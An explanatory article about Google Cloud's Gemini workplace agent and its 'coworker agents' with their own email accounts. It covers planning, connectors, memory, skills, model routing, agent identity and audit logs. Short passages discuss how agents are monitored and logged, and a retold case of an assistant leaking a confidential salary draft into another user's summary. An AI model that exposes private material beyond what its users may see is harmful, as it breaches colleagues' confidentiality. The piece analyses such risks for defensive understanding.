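# Google Cloud's Gemini workplace agent and its own email address

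## What did Google Cloud announce in October 2026?

On 8 October 2026 Google Cloud, the division of Google that sells computing services and software to organisations, announced the Gemini agent, an AI system that does office work for a company's employees. It runs on Google's servers, so it can keep working for hours or days after the employee has closed their laptop. Thomas Kurian, the division's chief executive, presented it in his keynote at Gemini at Work 2026, an annual Google event. Google's competitors OpenAI and Meta had both released their own agents in September, according to The News International's *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent for work* (2026).

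Kurian (2026) called the product "a single, universal agent for work" in *Gemini at Work 2026*, the written version of the keynote. It answers questions, handles knowledge work, makes images and other media, and writes and runs code. The press most often repeated Kurian's explanation to the audience of how to use it, "You give it objectives, not instructions," which Dotson (2026) reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*.

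Someone who gives an instruction, such as "Take the figures from this spreadsheet and turn them into a bar chart", has already worked out what needs doing. With an objective, such as "Have the quarterly sales review ready by Thursday", somebody still has to work out which figures matter, where they are and what the review should look like. Google claims that its software can now do that part too. Kurian said an agent can only work this way if it is connected to the user's workflows, the company's "systems of record" (the databases that hold the authoritative version of its orders, accounts or customer details) and the company's controls. Google starts with an advantage here because it already runs the email, calendars and files of every organisation that uses its office software.

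### What makes it an agent

A chatbot answers each message a person types, then waits for the next one. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. An AI agent puts the same kind of model in a loop and gives it tools. The model receives a goal and chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This repeats until the job is finished or a person has to step in. The American Bazaar's *Google launches Gemini agent as AI giants race to build autonomous workers* (2026) makes a similar distinction between conventional chatbots, which mainly respond to prompts, and the Gemini agent, which plans the steps towards an objective.

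Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, gave the example of preparing for an important meeting. Instead of going through old emails, finding the right documents, checking the latest numbers in a spreadsheet and putting it all together, an employee can ask the agent for a briefing. This saves more effort than a chatbot can. But an agent with access to email and company databases can also send the wrong message or change the wrong record before anyone has looked, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

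In practice the boundary is blurry, and Google had crossed it before October. A month earlier, Daley (2026), in *Less switching, more flow*, announced five "agentic capabilities" that let people prompt Gemini from inside Gmail, Drive or Chat to complete tasks spanning several applications, such as producing a formatted document or a structured spreadsheet. At its Next conference earlier in 2026, Google Cloud had also told customers that they needed agents capable of running for hours or days. The October announcement was therefore new less for any one ability than for offering a "single" agent, with one memory, that employees can reach from wherever they are working.

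### The products it sits on

Descriptions of the agent often refer to Google Workspace, the company's existing office suite for organisations. It includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive for file storage, Chat for messaging, and Docs, Sheets and Slides for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Each employee has a Workspace account with an email address, a calendar and file storage.

Gemini Enterprise is the paid product through which a company's employees use Google's AI models and agents. Google introduced it at the previous Gemini at Work, in October 2025, when Google Cloud described it as a way to bring Google's AI to every employee through a chat interface. In its launch post, *Gemini Enterprise*, Google argued that businesses had to go "beyond simple chatbots" and connect their data, tools and people on one platform. According to Axios' *Google unifies its AI for business efforts with Gemini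 Enterprise* (2025), a subscription cost $30 per person per month at the time. It included the latest Gemini models, tools for building agents with little or no programming, ready-made agents for jobs such as research, coding and data science, and an "agent finder" for sorting through thousands more from Google's partners.

That last feature shows how much Google's pitch changed in a year. In 2025 Google was selling a catalogue of agents in which employees had to find the right one, whereas in 2026 it was selling a single agent meant to work out what a job needs. Google kept the older product, which it had expanded at the Next conference into an app for employees and a separate Agent Platform. The new agent appears in that app, and Li (2026), in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*, also listed Workspace and third-party services. These services include Slack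 and Microsoft 365, so a company can use the agent without doing all its work in Google's software.

The new agent is easy to confuse with other Google products. Kurian's list of announcements calls it simply "Gemini", which is also the name of Google's family of AI models and of its chatbot app for the general public. It is also a different product from "Gemini Agent", which came out in November 2025 for individual users. Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025) described that earlier product as an experimental personal assistant that could browse the web, organise schedules and manage email.

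### What came with it

Kurian's post listed several announcements besides the agent, but most are better understood as parts of it than as separate products.

- **Gemini inside Workspace.** The agent works directly in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides, Sheets, Chat and Calendar, with the same memory, skills and controls that it has elsewhere. A skill, in Google's usage, is a reusable package of instructions and knowledge that teaches an agent one kind of task.
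- **Data and analytics skills.** Technical teams and ordinary business users can put questions to company data in plain language. Google promises useful answers within minutes.
- **Versions for finance and law.** These add tools, skills, knowledge and connectors (links to other systems) specific to financial services and legal teams. The American Bazaar reported that both were already in preview, and that Google was planning versions for government, health care and retail.
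- **Security and governance.** The American Bazaar's summary mentions administration, authorisation and permission controls, along with "secure sandboxing", which means running the agent's code in a sealed-off environment where a fault can do limited damage.

Google also said the agent would choose a suitable AI model for each task, and that the options would include Claude models from its competitor Anthropic. This is a notable concession for a company that builds its own frontier models, though Google presented it mainly as a way to improve results and keep customers' costs down.

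### Who could use it in October

Sood reported that Google had limited the agent to a private preview, in which Google chose the enterprise customers who could try it, so most companies could not yet use it. Several headlines used the word "launched", which most people would take to mean general availability, when any eligible customer can use a product on normal terms. Statements in launch-day articles that people can reach the agent from a phone, a browser or a desktop computer apply only to the selected customers.

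Early testers included the sportswear brand On, the e-commerce company Shopify and the payments company PayPal, according to *Google привносить агентний ШІ в Gemini*, a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Сизов, 2026).

Reports differed on whether Google planned to release the agent to the general public. Sood wrote on the day of the event that Google hadn't said. Two days later, Сизов reported that Google would start with businesses and then extend the agent to consumers, but gave no date for the consumer release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said this order would let the company work through the harder problems of security, scale and performance that such powerful agents bring. Сизов's account is probably the better guide to Google's intentions because it is more specific and cites a named executive for the reasoning.

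### The agent and the coworker

The email address drew the most attention, but much of the coverage wrongly assigned it to the unified agent. The headline of Hale's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (2026) described "a single universal agent for work" that would get "their own Gmail account", switching from one agent to several mid-sentence. The headline of Europa Press' *Google Cloud lanza el Agente Gemini unificado* (2026) likewise presented the unified agent as an AI workmate with its own email and Workspace account.

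The Gemini agent generally assists whichever employee is using it. If someone in the accounts department asks for a briefing, the agent prepares it and returns it to that person, which doesn't require a mailbox. A company can also create what Google calls "coworker agents", which are persistent forms of the Gemini agent with defined roles, and these are the agents that have email addresses. The American Bazaar, following Google's post, described them as digital teammates. Each has its own identity and email address, and can use the information that the organisation gives it. Dotson reported that the addresses take the form @agents.company.com, which would let a careful reader tell a coworker agent from a human colleague by the part after the @ sign.

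Some accounts also confuse sub-agents with coworker agents. For large jobs, the Gemini agent can start temporary sub-agents, have them work on different parts at the same time or one after another, and combine their results. Sood's article treats these helpers as if they were the same as the "AI coworkers" with email addresses, and Dotson's describes the main agent as spinning out "smaller coworker agents". The American Bazaar's account is the one to follow on this point because it keeps them apart. A sub-agent lasts only for an assignment, while a business deliberately sets up a coworker agent, which stays on the team afterwards.

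How much the announcement changes for a company depends on which kind of agent it uses. An employee who uses the Gemini agent as an assistant gets a more capable version of a tool that many offices already had, while a company that creates a coworker agent adds a new account to its systems, which colleagues can write to and include in group chats. Сизов reported that the log of a coworker agent's actions is tied to the agent and not to a person, unlike that of software that acts under an employee's name. "Single" is also a slightly odd description of the product, because one company could create dozens of coworker agents.

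### The adoption figures

Google used the event to show how widely businesses already use its AI. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, Kurian wrote that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, *Fortune* magazine's list of the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise. He also wrote that nearly 80% of all Google Cloud customers use its AI products, and that nearly 500 customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. Сизов reported that Pichai said Gemini had more than a billion monthly active users.

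All of these figures describe products that existed before 8 October, so none of them measures use of the new agent, which only selected customers could try. Most of the companies named in the coverage are likewise cited as customers of earlier products. Сизов's article lists BNP Paribas, Merck and Ulta Beauty, among others, as Gemini Enterprise customers, but not as testers of the agent.

The figures are also weak evidence of how widely office workers use Gemini Enterprise. A company counts as a user whether it has bought the product for one department or its entire workforce, so the Fortune 100 figure doesn't show how many people use it on a working day. The token count measures how much text the models process, but not what it is for. A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000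 every second, a volume that could easily come from automated systems, such as a customer-service bot or software that processes documents in bulk, with no office worker involved.

The 80% figure is probably the most informative of the numbers because it can be compared with an earlier one. In October 2025, Google said 65% of its cloud customers used its AI products. If it counted the same way both times, the share rose by nearly 15 percentage points in a year. That is good evidence that Google has many business customers to whom it can offer the agent, but it doesn't show how many of them will want to hand their work to it.

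## How does the agent turn an objective into finished work?

In one of Google's examples, which Li reported on launch day, a manager emails an employee to ask about a project. Suppose the project is the opening of a new warehouse and the manager wants a few slides on its progress by Friday. The employee passes the request to the Gemini agent and does other work instead of looking up the schedule, asking colleagues what has slipped, copying figures from the budget and building the slides.

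According to Kurian, whom Europa Press quoted in Spanish, the agent plans the work, uses skills and tools, connects to the company's systems and delivers a finished result inside the documents, email and programming environments that people already use. How each stage works is mostly inference, but fairly safe inference, because nearly all current agents run on the same loop of a model calling tools.

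### The objective and the plan

A language model works only with the text it receives, so the software around it first has to assemble that text. The text probably includes the employee's request, the manager's email, standing instructions from Google and the company, descriptions of the available tools, and anything in the agent's memory that seems relevant. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

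The request will usually leave out a lot. Google says the agent can fill in the missing details. In its example, reported by Europa Press, a user asks the agent to arrange a meeting with the usual group of regional event managers without giving any names or email addresses. In the warehouse case, the agent has to work out which project the manager means and what "progress" covers. If the company is opening two warehouses, a sensible employee would ask which one. Developers can build agents to do the same, but an agent that guesses wrong may produce slides about the wrong warehouse.

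The employee may not need to ask first. According to Europa Press, Gemini in Workspace also has a "proactive" side that suggests tasks and highlights inbox messages, so it could flag the manager's email and offer to deal with it.

The model then writes a plan, which in most agents is a plain-language list of steps: find the current schedule, compare it with the original dates, get the spending to date, find out the reasons for any delay, make the slides, check them. The list stays in the context window, and the model revises it as results come in. If the schedule is three months old, for example, the model can add a step to look for a newer one in the team's chat. Older office automation can't do this, because a programmer has to set every step in advance. This flexibility also means that two runs of the same job may follow different steps and reach slightly different answers.

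### Getting the company's data

The agent reaches information through connectors. Dotson listed a long range of them:

- **Collaboration:** Workspace, Microsoft Office, Teams, Slack and Confluence.
- **Software development and project tracking:** Git and Jira.
- **Business systems:** Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records, and ServiceNow, which handles internal requests such as IT problems.
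- **Databases:** BigQuery, Databricks, Postgres and Snowflake.
- **Files** on people's desktop computers.

Europa Press also lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and use outside tools and data. An MCP server gives the agent's software a list of available actions, with a description of each and the information each requires. The model can then use them like any other tool. A company with its own warehouse system could connect it through an MCP server without waiting for Google to build a connector.

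An agent with access to thousands of documents still has to find the right one. Google already has a system for this called Workspace Intelligence, announced in April 2026. *Google's company memory is personal* (Reynar, 2026) described it as organisation-wide and built for retrieval. Google says it turns "your scattered emails, chats, and files into a cohesive knowledge graph". A knowledge graph records things and the relations between them. For example, it might record that a spreadsheet belongs to the warehouse project and that a certain person runs that project. Workspace Intelligence covers the main Workspace applications and connects to Asana, Jira and Salesforce. The new agent very likely draws on it, since the meeting example depends on this sort of knowledge.

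Reynar objects that search can find what people in a company said, but a team also needs to know what it decided. He was writing on the blog of this+that, which sells its own workplace software, but the difficulty is real. The warehouse emails might contain three opening dates, each given for good reason at the time. A search will return all three, and the agent then has to infer which one still holds, perhaps from the dates of the messages or the seniority of the senders. Either can point to the wrong date.

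### Splitting the job between sub-agents

In the warehouse job, one of the Gemini agent's temporary sub-agents might review the schedule, another might review the budget, and a third might search the project's messages for explanations of delays. In the usual design, each sub-agent runs its own loop and returns only a short summary to the main agent.

Besides saving time, splitting a job among sub-agents reduces its cost, which otherwise rises faster than the job's length. At every step, the software normally sends the model the whole record of the job so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 in total over n steps. A job of 200 steps therefore takes 20.1 million tokens, although the record never exceeds 200,000. Ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each process only 2.1 million tokens over the same number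 of steps. In real systems the difference is smaller, because they reuse computation on unchanged text and the main agent uses extra tokens to read the summaries. Even so, a company that runs many long jobs has a strong reason to split them up.

The weak point is the summary each sub-agent returns. A sub-agent that reduces 400 messages to a paragraph chooses what to leave out, and the main agent won't normally see what is missing. If the budget sub-agent reports an overspend on shelving and the one reading the messages omits the supplier's promise of a refund, the slides will be wrong even though neither sub-agent reported anything false.

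Dotson reported that the agent shares a single set of memories and context with all its sub-agents. Each sub-agent can probably draw on this set when it needs to. If every sub-agent had to read all of it, most of the saving would disappear.

### Writing and running code

An agent comparing planned and actual spending across 40,000 invoices is better off writing a short program than reading the invoices one by one. The model writes the code, the software runs it, and the model reads the output. If the program fails, the error message goes into the context window and the model tries again. Google keeps this code in a sandbox and sends the agents' traffic through Agent Gateway, which Europa Press described as a firewall with AI.

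Google aims this ability at data engineers and business users. Europa Press reported that Gemini turns engineers' plain-language requests into code for PySpark, a tool for processing datasets too big for one computer. Business users get reports in real time and need no technical background. Engineers are better placed to catch errors because they can read the code. A program that adds up the wrong column still runs, and a warehouse manager looking at the resulting chart can't easily spot the mistake.

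The slides need figures from a database, a chart and some explanation. Because a single agent handles all three, the employee doesn't have to move material between AI tools. Other programs can also use all of these abilities through one API, or programming interface, according to Europa Press.

### Delivering the result

The agent next has to make the slides, which is the least novel part of the job because Gemini could already do it with the Workspace features Daley announced in September. Dotson quoted Kurian as saying, "You delegate an outcome and come back to finished work." In this case, the agent would tell the employee that the deck was ready, perhaps with a draft reply to the manager.

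In most agents, the model decides when the work is finished, then stops calling tools and writes a closing message. Developers can make this more reliable by having the model check the result first, for instance by looking at an image of each slide or comparing the totals with the source. An employee still has good reason to read the deck before it goes to the manager, and checking is much easier if the agent cites the source of each figure.

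Some objectives require the agent to change a company system, for example by entering a new opening date in Jira. The employee can throw away bad slides, but colleagues may book lorries for a wrong date before anyone notices the mistake.

### Why a job can run for days with the laptop shut

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so everything that defines a job in progress, including the objective, the plan and the results so far, has to be stored. The Gemini agent stores it on Google's servers, and the employee's laptop only displays the work and passes on messages. This should let the software save a job after any step and resume it on a different machine, so that one failed server doesn't wipe out two days of work.

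Google had been building components for this kind of agent for some time. In April 2026, Kurian said that long-running and autonomous agents need more persistent collective memory and firmer grounding in company data, according to TechTarget's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform adds 'connective tissue' to Vertex AI*. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by July, Google had made two of these components, Agent Runtime and Agent Memory Bank, generally available to businesses that build their own agents for longer tasks. The Gemini agent probably runs on these or similar components.

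An agent that works on a job for three days is probably computing for only part of that time. It may spend much of the three days waiting for a colleague's answer, overnight sales figures or someone's approval. Waiting costs very little because no model is running. When the reply or data arrives, the software loads the saved record and calls the model again.

Dotson used the term "persistent execution" to describe how the agent keeps one set of memories and context across every channel. This is separate from continuing a long job after the user closes the browser, and a system could do either without the other. The Gemini agent is supposed to do both.

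Those places include the web, phones, desktop computers, Slack, Microsoft 365 and, according to Dotson, the command line (the text window where programmers type instructions). All of them give access to the same stored record, so a user can, in Sood's example, start a task on a laptop and switch to a phone without explaining it again. In the warehouse case, the employee should be able to write "Leave out the staffing costs" in Slack on the train and find the deck changed on arriving at the office.

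Files on a desktop computer are a likely exception. Software in a data centre can't read a spreadsheet on a laptop that is switched off unless it copied the file beforehand. Keeping the files in Drive or another online store avoids this problem for jobs that run overnight.

### Four kinds of memory

Agents without memory treat every interaction as the first, so they repeat questions and lose track of the user's preferences, as Google Cloud explained in July 2025. Putting all the old conversations into the context window is expensive and slows the agent down, so designers store different information in different ways. They commonly distinguish four kinds of memory, with names borrowed from psychology, and each has a rough counterpart in Google's products.

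- **Working memory** is whatever is in the context window at the moment, such as the plan for the slides and the budget figures just fetched. It is gone once the job ends, unless the software saves it somewhere.
- **Episodic memory** is a record of particular past events. It might include last month's progress report and the manager's complaint that it was too long. Gemini Enterprise already has a feature called Memory that learns from a user's past conversations with Gemini, Reynar reported.
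- **Semantic memory** holds facts apart from the occasion on which the agent met them, such as who the manager is or when the financial year starts. Users of Gemini Enterprise can add a fact by starting a prompt with "Remember that…" and can ask Gemini to forget one. The Workspace Intelligence graph holds similar knowledge for the whole organisation.
- **Procedural memory** is knowledge of how to do something, such as how this company lays out a progress report. In the Gemini agent, this is mostly the job of skills.

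The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for programmers who build agents, gives a good idea of how the long-term kinds of memory work. The simplest of the three options on adk.dev stores whole conversations and searches them for matching words. A second option uses a language model to extract the meaningful information from each conversation and merge it with existing memories. If an employee says in March that the manager likes detailed reports and in June that she now wants a single page, this kind of system should keep the newer preference. A keyword search would find both remarks, and the model would have to work out which one is current.

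The second and third options also search by meaning, and the third keeps full conversations in an index. Software for this kind of search typically converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about "delays" can then bring up a message saying that the builders are running two weeks behind, even though they share no words.

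Extraction may also introduce mistakes, because the model that writes the memory can misread an instruction. "Leave out the staffing costs" could apply to one deck or be a standing preference. If the user meant one deck but the software saves a preference, it will omit staffing costs from reports for months without telling the user.

Another difficulty is that the existing Memory feature in Gemini Enterprise is personal, as Reynar pointed out. It also draws on the user's mail, calendar and documents, and it is on by default, though administrators can switch it off for everyone. If one employee tells Gemini to remember that the warehouse opening has moved to March, a colleague's Gemini can't use that memory. Teams can share files and notes on a topic in Gemini Enterprise Projects, but somebody has to add the change there.

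It is unclear how much the new agent changes this. Europa Press reported that the agent learns continuously from a user's interactions, objectives and working relationships, which sounds like a fuller version of the same personal feature. "One memory" therefore most likely means one memory per person across all their devices and applications. According to Dotson, coworker agents have their own persistent storage.

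### Skills

A connector gives the agent access to the budget, while a skill might define "committed" spending at this company as signed orders and specify that progress reports put risks first. Dotson reported that the agent comes with a global library of skills and that users can write their own and publish them in a company-wide registry.

Users can also ask the agent to turn a task into a reusable template. This may be the most useful of the three, because few people write down how they do their jobs. Once the employee has corrected the warehouse slides a couple of times and the manager is happy, the agent can save the sources, the order of the steps and the layout as a skill that somebody else can use next month or for the next warehouse.

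According to Europa Press, Google's AI chooses the best skill for each task, partly to save tokens. In common designs, the model first sees only a line or two about each skill, and the software loads the full instructions once the model has picked one. With 500 skills, descriptions of 50 tokens each would take up 25,000 tokens, while full instructions of 3,000 tokens each would take up 1.5 million. The model's choice then depends heavily on the quality of those descriptions.

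A skill made from one successful job can also preserve choices that only made sense for that job. For example, the employee may have taken the figures from a temporary copy of the budget because the real one was locked that day. A person repeating the job would probably remember why, but the template may still point to the copy. Once the skill is in the company registry, everyone who uses it gets the stale figures, so a company would benefit from having someone who knows the work review a skill before sharing it.

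### Choosing a model for each job

The Gemini agent automatically chooses a model for each task, a process called model routing. Dotson reported that it might send simple everyday work to Gemini Flash, a small, quick model, and long jobs to "a flagship frontier model like Argon". Europa Press also names Argon, as the model for advanced reasoning, along with Omni for images and other media and Gemma for light workloads that run close to the user. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both outlets were covering the same announcement, so their agreement shows that Google used the name Argon but isn't independent evidence of what the model can do.

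Routing matters because the best models cost far more to run than small ones. Suppose a large model costs ten times as much per token as a small one, and the router sends 80% of the work to the small one. The average cost per token is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the small model's, 72% less than using the large model for everything. Google also says its new TPU 8i chip offers 80% better price-performance than the previous generation. If that figure is accurate and Google passed the whole gain on to customers, the same work would cost them about 44% less. Europa Press reported that Google wants companies to be able to run hundreds or thousands of agents without runaway cloud bills.

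The difficult part of routing is predicting which tasks will be hard. Routers generally use a small model or a set of rules to estimate difficulty from the request, and some systems try the cheaper model first and switch to a more capable one if its answer fails a check. The manager's email looks easy until the agent finds three opening dates and a budget that doesn't add up, by which time a small model may already be doing the work. With sub-agents, the system could route each part separately, using Flash to collect the files and Argon to reconcile them, though Google's version may work differently. Administrators can limit the choice of models.

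Dotson reported that Google plans to offer other companies' models and open models later, in addition to Anthropic's Claude. A company might want Claude because its programmers prefer it or because it does better on a kind of task the company cares about. Access to Claude also gives customers some protection if Google's own models fall behind for a time.

Google's statement, as Dotson reported it, covers Claude's availability but leaves open whether Anthropic receives data from companies that use Claude this way. The controls Europa Press described cover the agents' identities, permissions, logs and network traffic, but not outside model suppliers. Google Cloud already sells Claude to developers as a service that runs on Google's infrastructure. If the agent uses the same service, which seems likely, the warehouse budget wouldn't have to travel to Anthropic's servers. But where a model runs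 doesn't by itself determine who may read or keep the text it processes, so a bank or a law firm should get the answer in its contract before it lets the router choose Claude.

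## What does it mean that the agent has its own email address?

Suppose the company opening the warehouse sets up a coworker agent to deal with its shelving supplier. The agent's address might be shelving@agents.company.com, with the company's own domain replacing "company.com". The address comes with a full Workspace account. *Agentes compañeros Gemini* (Blanco, 2026) lists email, a calendar, Drive storage and an entry in the company directory, which is roughly what a new employee gets. Workspace uses accounts to determine who may open a file, who changed it and who sent a message. An agent with its own account therefore appears in all those records separately from the people it works for.

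### How colleagues use the account

Colleagues can email the agent or copy it into a thread, and because it is in the directory, its address should come up as they start typing its name. They can presumably also @-mention it in Chat or tag it in a document comment, as they would a colleague. A comment such as "Please check this total against the latest quotation" gives the agent the task and shows it where the answer belongs.

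Any of these messages can start the agent working. Google Cloud says an agent can run continuously on its Agent Runtime for up to seven days. If coworker agents use the same system, one that stays on a team for a year works in many shorter runs, and its mailbox, files and memory carry the work from one run to the next.

The calendar is the oddest part of the account, since a program that can handle several jobs at once is never really busy. The calendar could still hold recurring work, such as a check on deliveries every Monday. Meeting invitations also often include agendas and documents, so people may invite the agent mostly to share these with it.

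Google Docs keeps a version history, which shows earlier versions of a document and which account made each change. A coworker agent's edits appear there under its own name. If the agent changes the opening date in the warehouse plan from March to May, the manager can see that the agent did it and restore the old version without first asking colleagues whether they made the change.

### One wrong price, sent in three ways

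Companies had ways to let software act in their offices long before they could give it a mailbox. A single mistake is enough to compare these methods. Suppose a company has agreed to pay £48 each for 400 shelving units, but an agent confirming the order reads an old quotation and writes £54. The company will pay an extra £2,400 if nobody notices.

Software can borrow an employee's login. Suppose Maria, who handles purchasing, clicks "Allow" on a consent screen. Google then issues the software a token, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. The token lets the software act as Maria without learning her password, but its "scopes" limit it to certain kinds of action, such as reading files or sending mail.

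The supplier receives an email with the wrong price from maria@company.com, perhaps in a thread Maria has been writing in herself, and has no reason to suspect that software wrote it. The mail log also lists Maria as the sender. An administrator may be able to trace the message through a separate log of connected apps' activity, but only if somebody thinks to look. The agent could read everything Maria could, including files unrelated to shelving. When she leaves and the company suspends her account, the token stops working, and the agent may stop halfway through an order.

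The main objection to this arrangement is how much the software can read. Blanco retold a story from dev.to, a site for programmers, about a product manager who gave a chat assistant access to an entire Drive so that it could write a quarterly summary. Hours later, an engineer asked the assistant for a weekly summary across departments. Under the heading "Executive feedback", the summary included part of a confidential draft about the product manager's salary and bonus. Blanco warned that outsiders can't verify the story, but it is plausible because the same account had access to both documents. Blanco also considers telling an assistant to ignore private material a fragile safeguard, since the wording of the prompt is then the only barrier.

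Blanco overstates the problem, though, in writing that a token lends the assistant the employee's complete identity. Google offers developers a narrower scope that covers only the files a user has created or opened with the app. But an assistant limited to those files can't search for a document the user has forgotten about, which is much of what people want it for.

Agents will keep using people's logins for a long time. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, November 2026) announced the general availability of Google's MCP servers for Workspace. Other agents can use these servers to reach Workspace data, and these connections normally rely on a user's permission. The Gemini agent itself most likely works on Maria's permission when she uses it as her assistant.

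A service account belongs to software rather than to an employee. IT departments have long used them for jobs like nightly backups, and they often let several programs share one because each account takes work to set up and maintain. The agent might, for example, share purchasing@company.com with a program that processes invoices and another that follows up on late deliveries.

The supplier now sees a message from the purchasing department and probably assumes that someone there wrote it. The log shows that the purchasing account sent the price, but perhaps not which of the three programs was using it. All three can read anything that any one of them needs, so an agent that only checks shelf prices can also open the bank details on the invoices. The programs keep working when Maria leaves, which is a major attraction of a service account. But the account may keep running after the only person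 who knew its purpose has left, and if she kept a copy of its key, she can still get in.

The service accounts that Google Cloud provides for programmers don't have mailboxes. To send email from Workspace, such an account has to act as an employee, and an administrator can authorise it to act as anyone in the company. A leaked key to an account with that power is far more dangerous than a leaked token from Maria.

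If the agent has its own account, the email giving the supplier the wrong price comes from shelving@agents.company.com. The log names the agent, and no other program uses that account, so an administrator can quickly find everything else the agent sent that week and check whether other suppliers received wrong prices. At least in principle, the agent can read only what colleagues have shared with it. When Maria leaves, the agent keeps working and keeps its own files.

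Maria's departure can still cause trouble. If the quotations were in her personal Drive and the company deletes her account without transferring them, the agent loses them too. Someone else also has to take charge of the agent, or the supplier's complaint about the price could arrive in a mailbox that no person reads.

### How Google's systems know which agent is asking

Anyone can type an email address, so Drive has to verify that a request really comes from the shelving agent before opening a file for it. Google announced Agent Identity for this purpose at its Next conference on 22 April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google puts Gemini Enterprise at the heart of the new agentic taskforce* (2026) described it as a traceable digital ID that lets a company track and audit an agent's work. Channel Insider's *Google Cloud Makes Key Agentic AI Announcements at Next '26* listed it with Agent Registry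 and Agent Gateway as central controls over every agent, including those not built on Google's platform.

In April, this was mainly a tool for administrators. The "Inbox" Google added to Gemini Enterprise that month was for people to check which of their agents had finished, failed or needed an answer. In October, Google gave agents their own inboxes and put the agents in the directory. It had also become firmer about registration. SiliconANGLE wrote in April that a company could give each agent an identity, while Europa Press reported in October that Google requires companies to register every agent and manage it separately, like an employee.

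Security engineers call an identity "cryptographically attested" when a trusted system has checked what a piece of software is and vouches for it with a digital signature. Google's design may differ in its details, but the process usually works like this:

1. The platform starts the agent and checks which agent it is and which company it belongs to.
2. The software creates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key makes signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones.
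3. The platform issues a certificate, a short file stating that this public key belongs to the shelving agent, and signs it with the platform's own private key.
4. When the agent needs a file, the software around the model presents the certificate and uses the agent's private key to prove that the certificate is its own. Drive checks the proof and the platform's signature, then looks up what the shelving agent may open.

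Certificates of this kind often expire within hours, so a thief who copied the private key couldn't use it for long, whereas a stolen password or service account key may work for years. The private key can also be kept out of the model's input, so that nobody can get the model to reveal it in an email.

Once the agent has its own identity in Drive, an administrator can apply the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program should have only the access its job requires. Maria may be able to open 12,000 files, while the agent needs only 40 quotations. The company can give the agent access to those 40 without changing Maria's access.

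Europa Press reported that an agent's permissions depend on its role and that administrators always approve them. This seems to conflict with Google's statement that users and their teams decide what a coworker agent can see. Most likely, administrators approve the systems and actions that a role covers, and colleagues then share individual files and folders.

Least privilege can't "eliminate any risk", contrary to SiliconANGLE's report. The shelving agent needs access to the quotations and permission to write to the supplier, which is enough for it to send the wrong price. Attestation establishes which agent made a request, but the signature is equally valid if the request is mistaken.

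### What the audit trail can explain

A good audit trail for the wrong price would show that Maria's request reached the agent at 9:02, the agent opened the old quotation at 9:03, and it wrote to the supplier at 9:05. An administrator could then see where the £54 came from and remove the old quotation before it caused another mistake.

Europa Press reported that Google also wants to use these logs to detect unusual behaviour early. Separate accounts should help a lot. A purchasing agent that suddenly opens 300 personnel files from its own account is obviously doing something strange, but the same activity might look normal if the agent were using a personnel manager's login.

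If six colleagues can give the agent work, an investigator needs the log to show whose request led to the email and what that person asked for, as well as the agent's name. Maria may have written "confirm at £48", or "use the price in the quotation" without noticing that the folder held two quotations. The log doesn't determine who has to pay for the mistake, which is a legal question.

SiliconANGLE reported that Google wants companies to understand "why" their agents do things as well as "what" they do. The "why" is much harder to record. A log can list the files that went into the context window before the model wrote £54. The model can also explain its choice, but these explanations are sometimes wrong, so the list of files is better evidence.

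### Does it see only what people share with it?

Blanco quoted Google's claim that coworker agents "only have access to the context that you or your team members provide". This is probably true on the first day. In Blanco's example, an administrator creates the account, and an employee then shares one project folder with the agent's address as a Reader, which lets the agent read the files but not change them. This is far safer than giving the agent a token for a whole Drive. Whether the claim stays true after the first day depends on how carefully people share, and they often share more than they realise.

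Sharing a folder normally also shares its subfolders and anything added later. When Maria shares the "Shelving" folder with the agent in October, it may contain only quotations. If a colleague saves a list of planned redundancies there in December, the agent can open the list immediately, even though nobody decided to give it access.

Mailing lists can expose even more. An agent that joins warehouse-team@company.com receives everything people send to the list from then on. Because Drive gives a group's members the group's access, the agent can also open files that people have already shared with the list, which could include five years of documents.

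The risk with email comes from quoted text. When a buyer copies the agent into the thirtieth message of a thread, the agent usually receives the earlier 29 as well, and one of them may contain a rival supplier's price. The agent could then include that price in its reply, because it has no way to detect that the buyer meant to keep it private.

Many companies also have files that anyone in the organisation can open. It's unclear from Google's short description whether a coworker agent counts as "anyone in the organisation". If it does, it could open files that nobody chose to share with it.

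The agent's access also builds up over time, because people share a folder to get something done and have little reason to remove the agent afterwards. Long-serving employees accumulate access in the same way, but an agent might search every folder for each request, including those a person would never open. Removing its access to a folder may not fully undo the sharing, because its earlier notes and copies could remain in its persistent storage.

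Something like the salary leak in Blanco's story could therefore happen with a coworker agent too. Sharing only a single project folder with the agent would have prevented the original leak, provided the draft about pay was somewhere else. But if the director had also shared a folder on pay with the same agent for another job, the engineer's request for a summary would have gone to an account that could read both. To prevent a leak, the agent's software would have to check what the engineer may see as well as what the agent may see. A simpler precaution is to set up separate agents for purchasing and personnel, though the company then has more accounts to manage.

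### What the address tells an outsider

Only whoever controls company.com can create the subdomain in "@agents.company.com", and mail systems have standard checks for whether a message came from a server that the domain's owner has authorised. If the email with the wrong price passes those checks, the supplier can be almost certain that it came from the customer's own system and not from a fraudster. The supplier could also set up a rule that holds every order from such an address until a person has read it.

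The address is less helpful to someone who doesn't know Google's convention. Many phones show only the sender's display name, which might be "Shelving" or "Anna". Even the full address could mislead, because insurers and travel companies already use the word "agents" for people. A fraudster who can't send mail from agents.company.com could still register company-agents.com if it's available, and that looks just as official to most readers.

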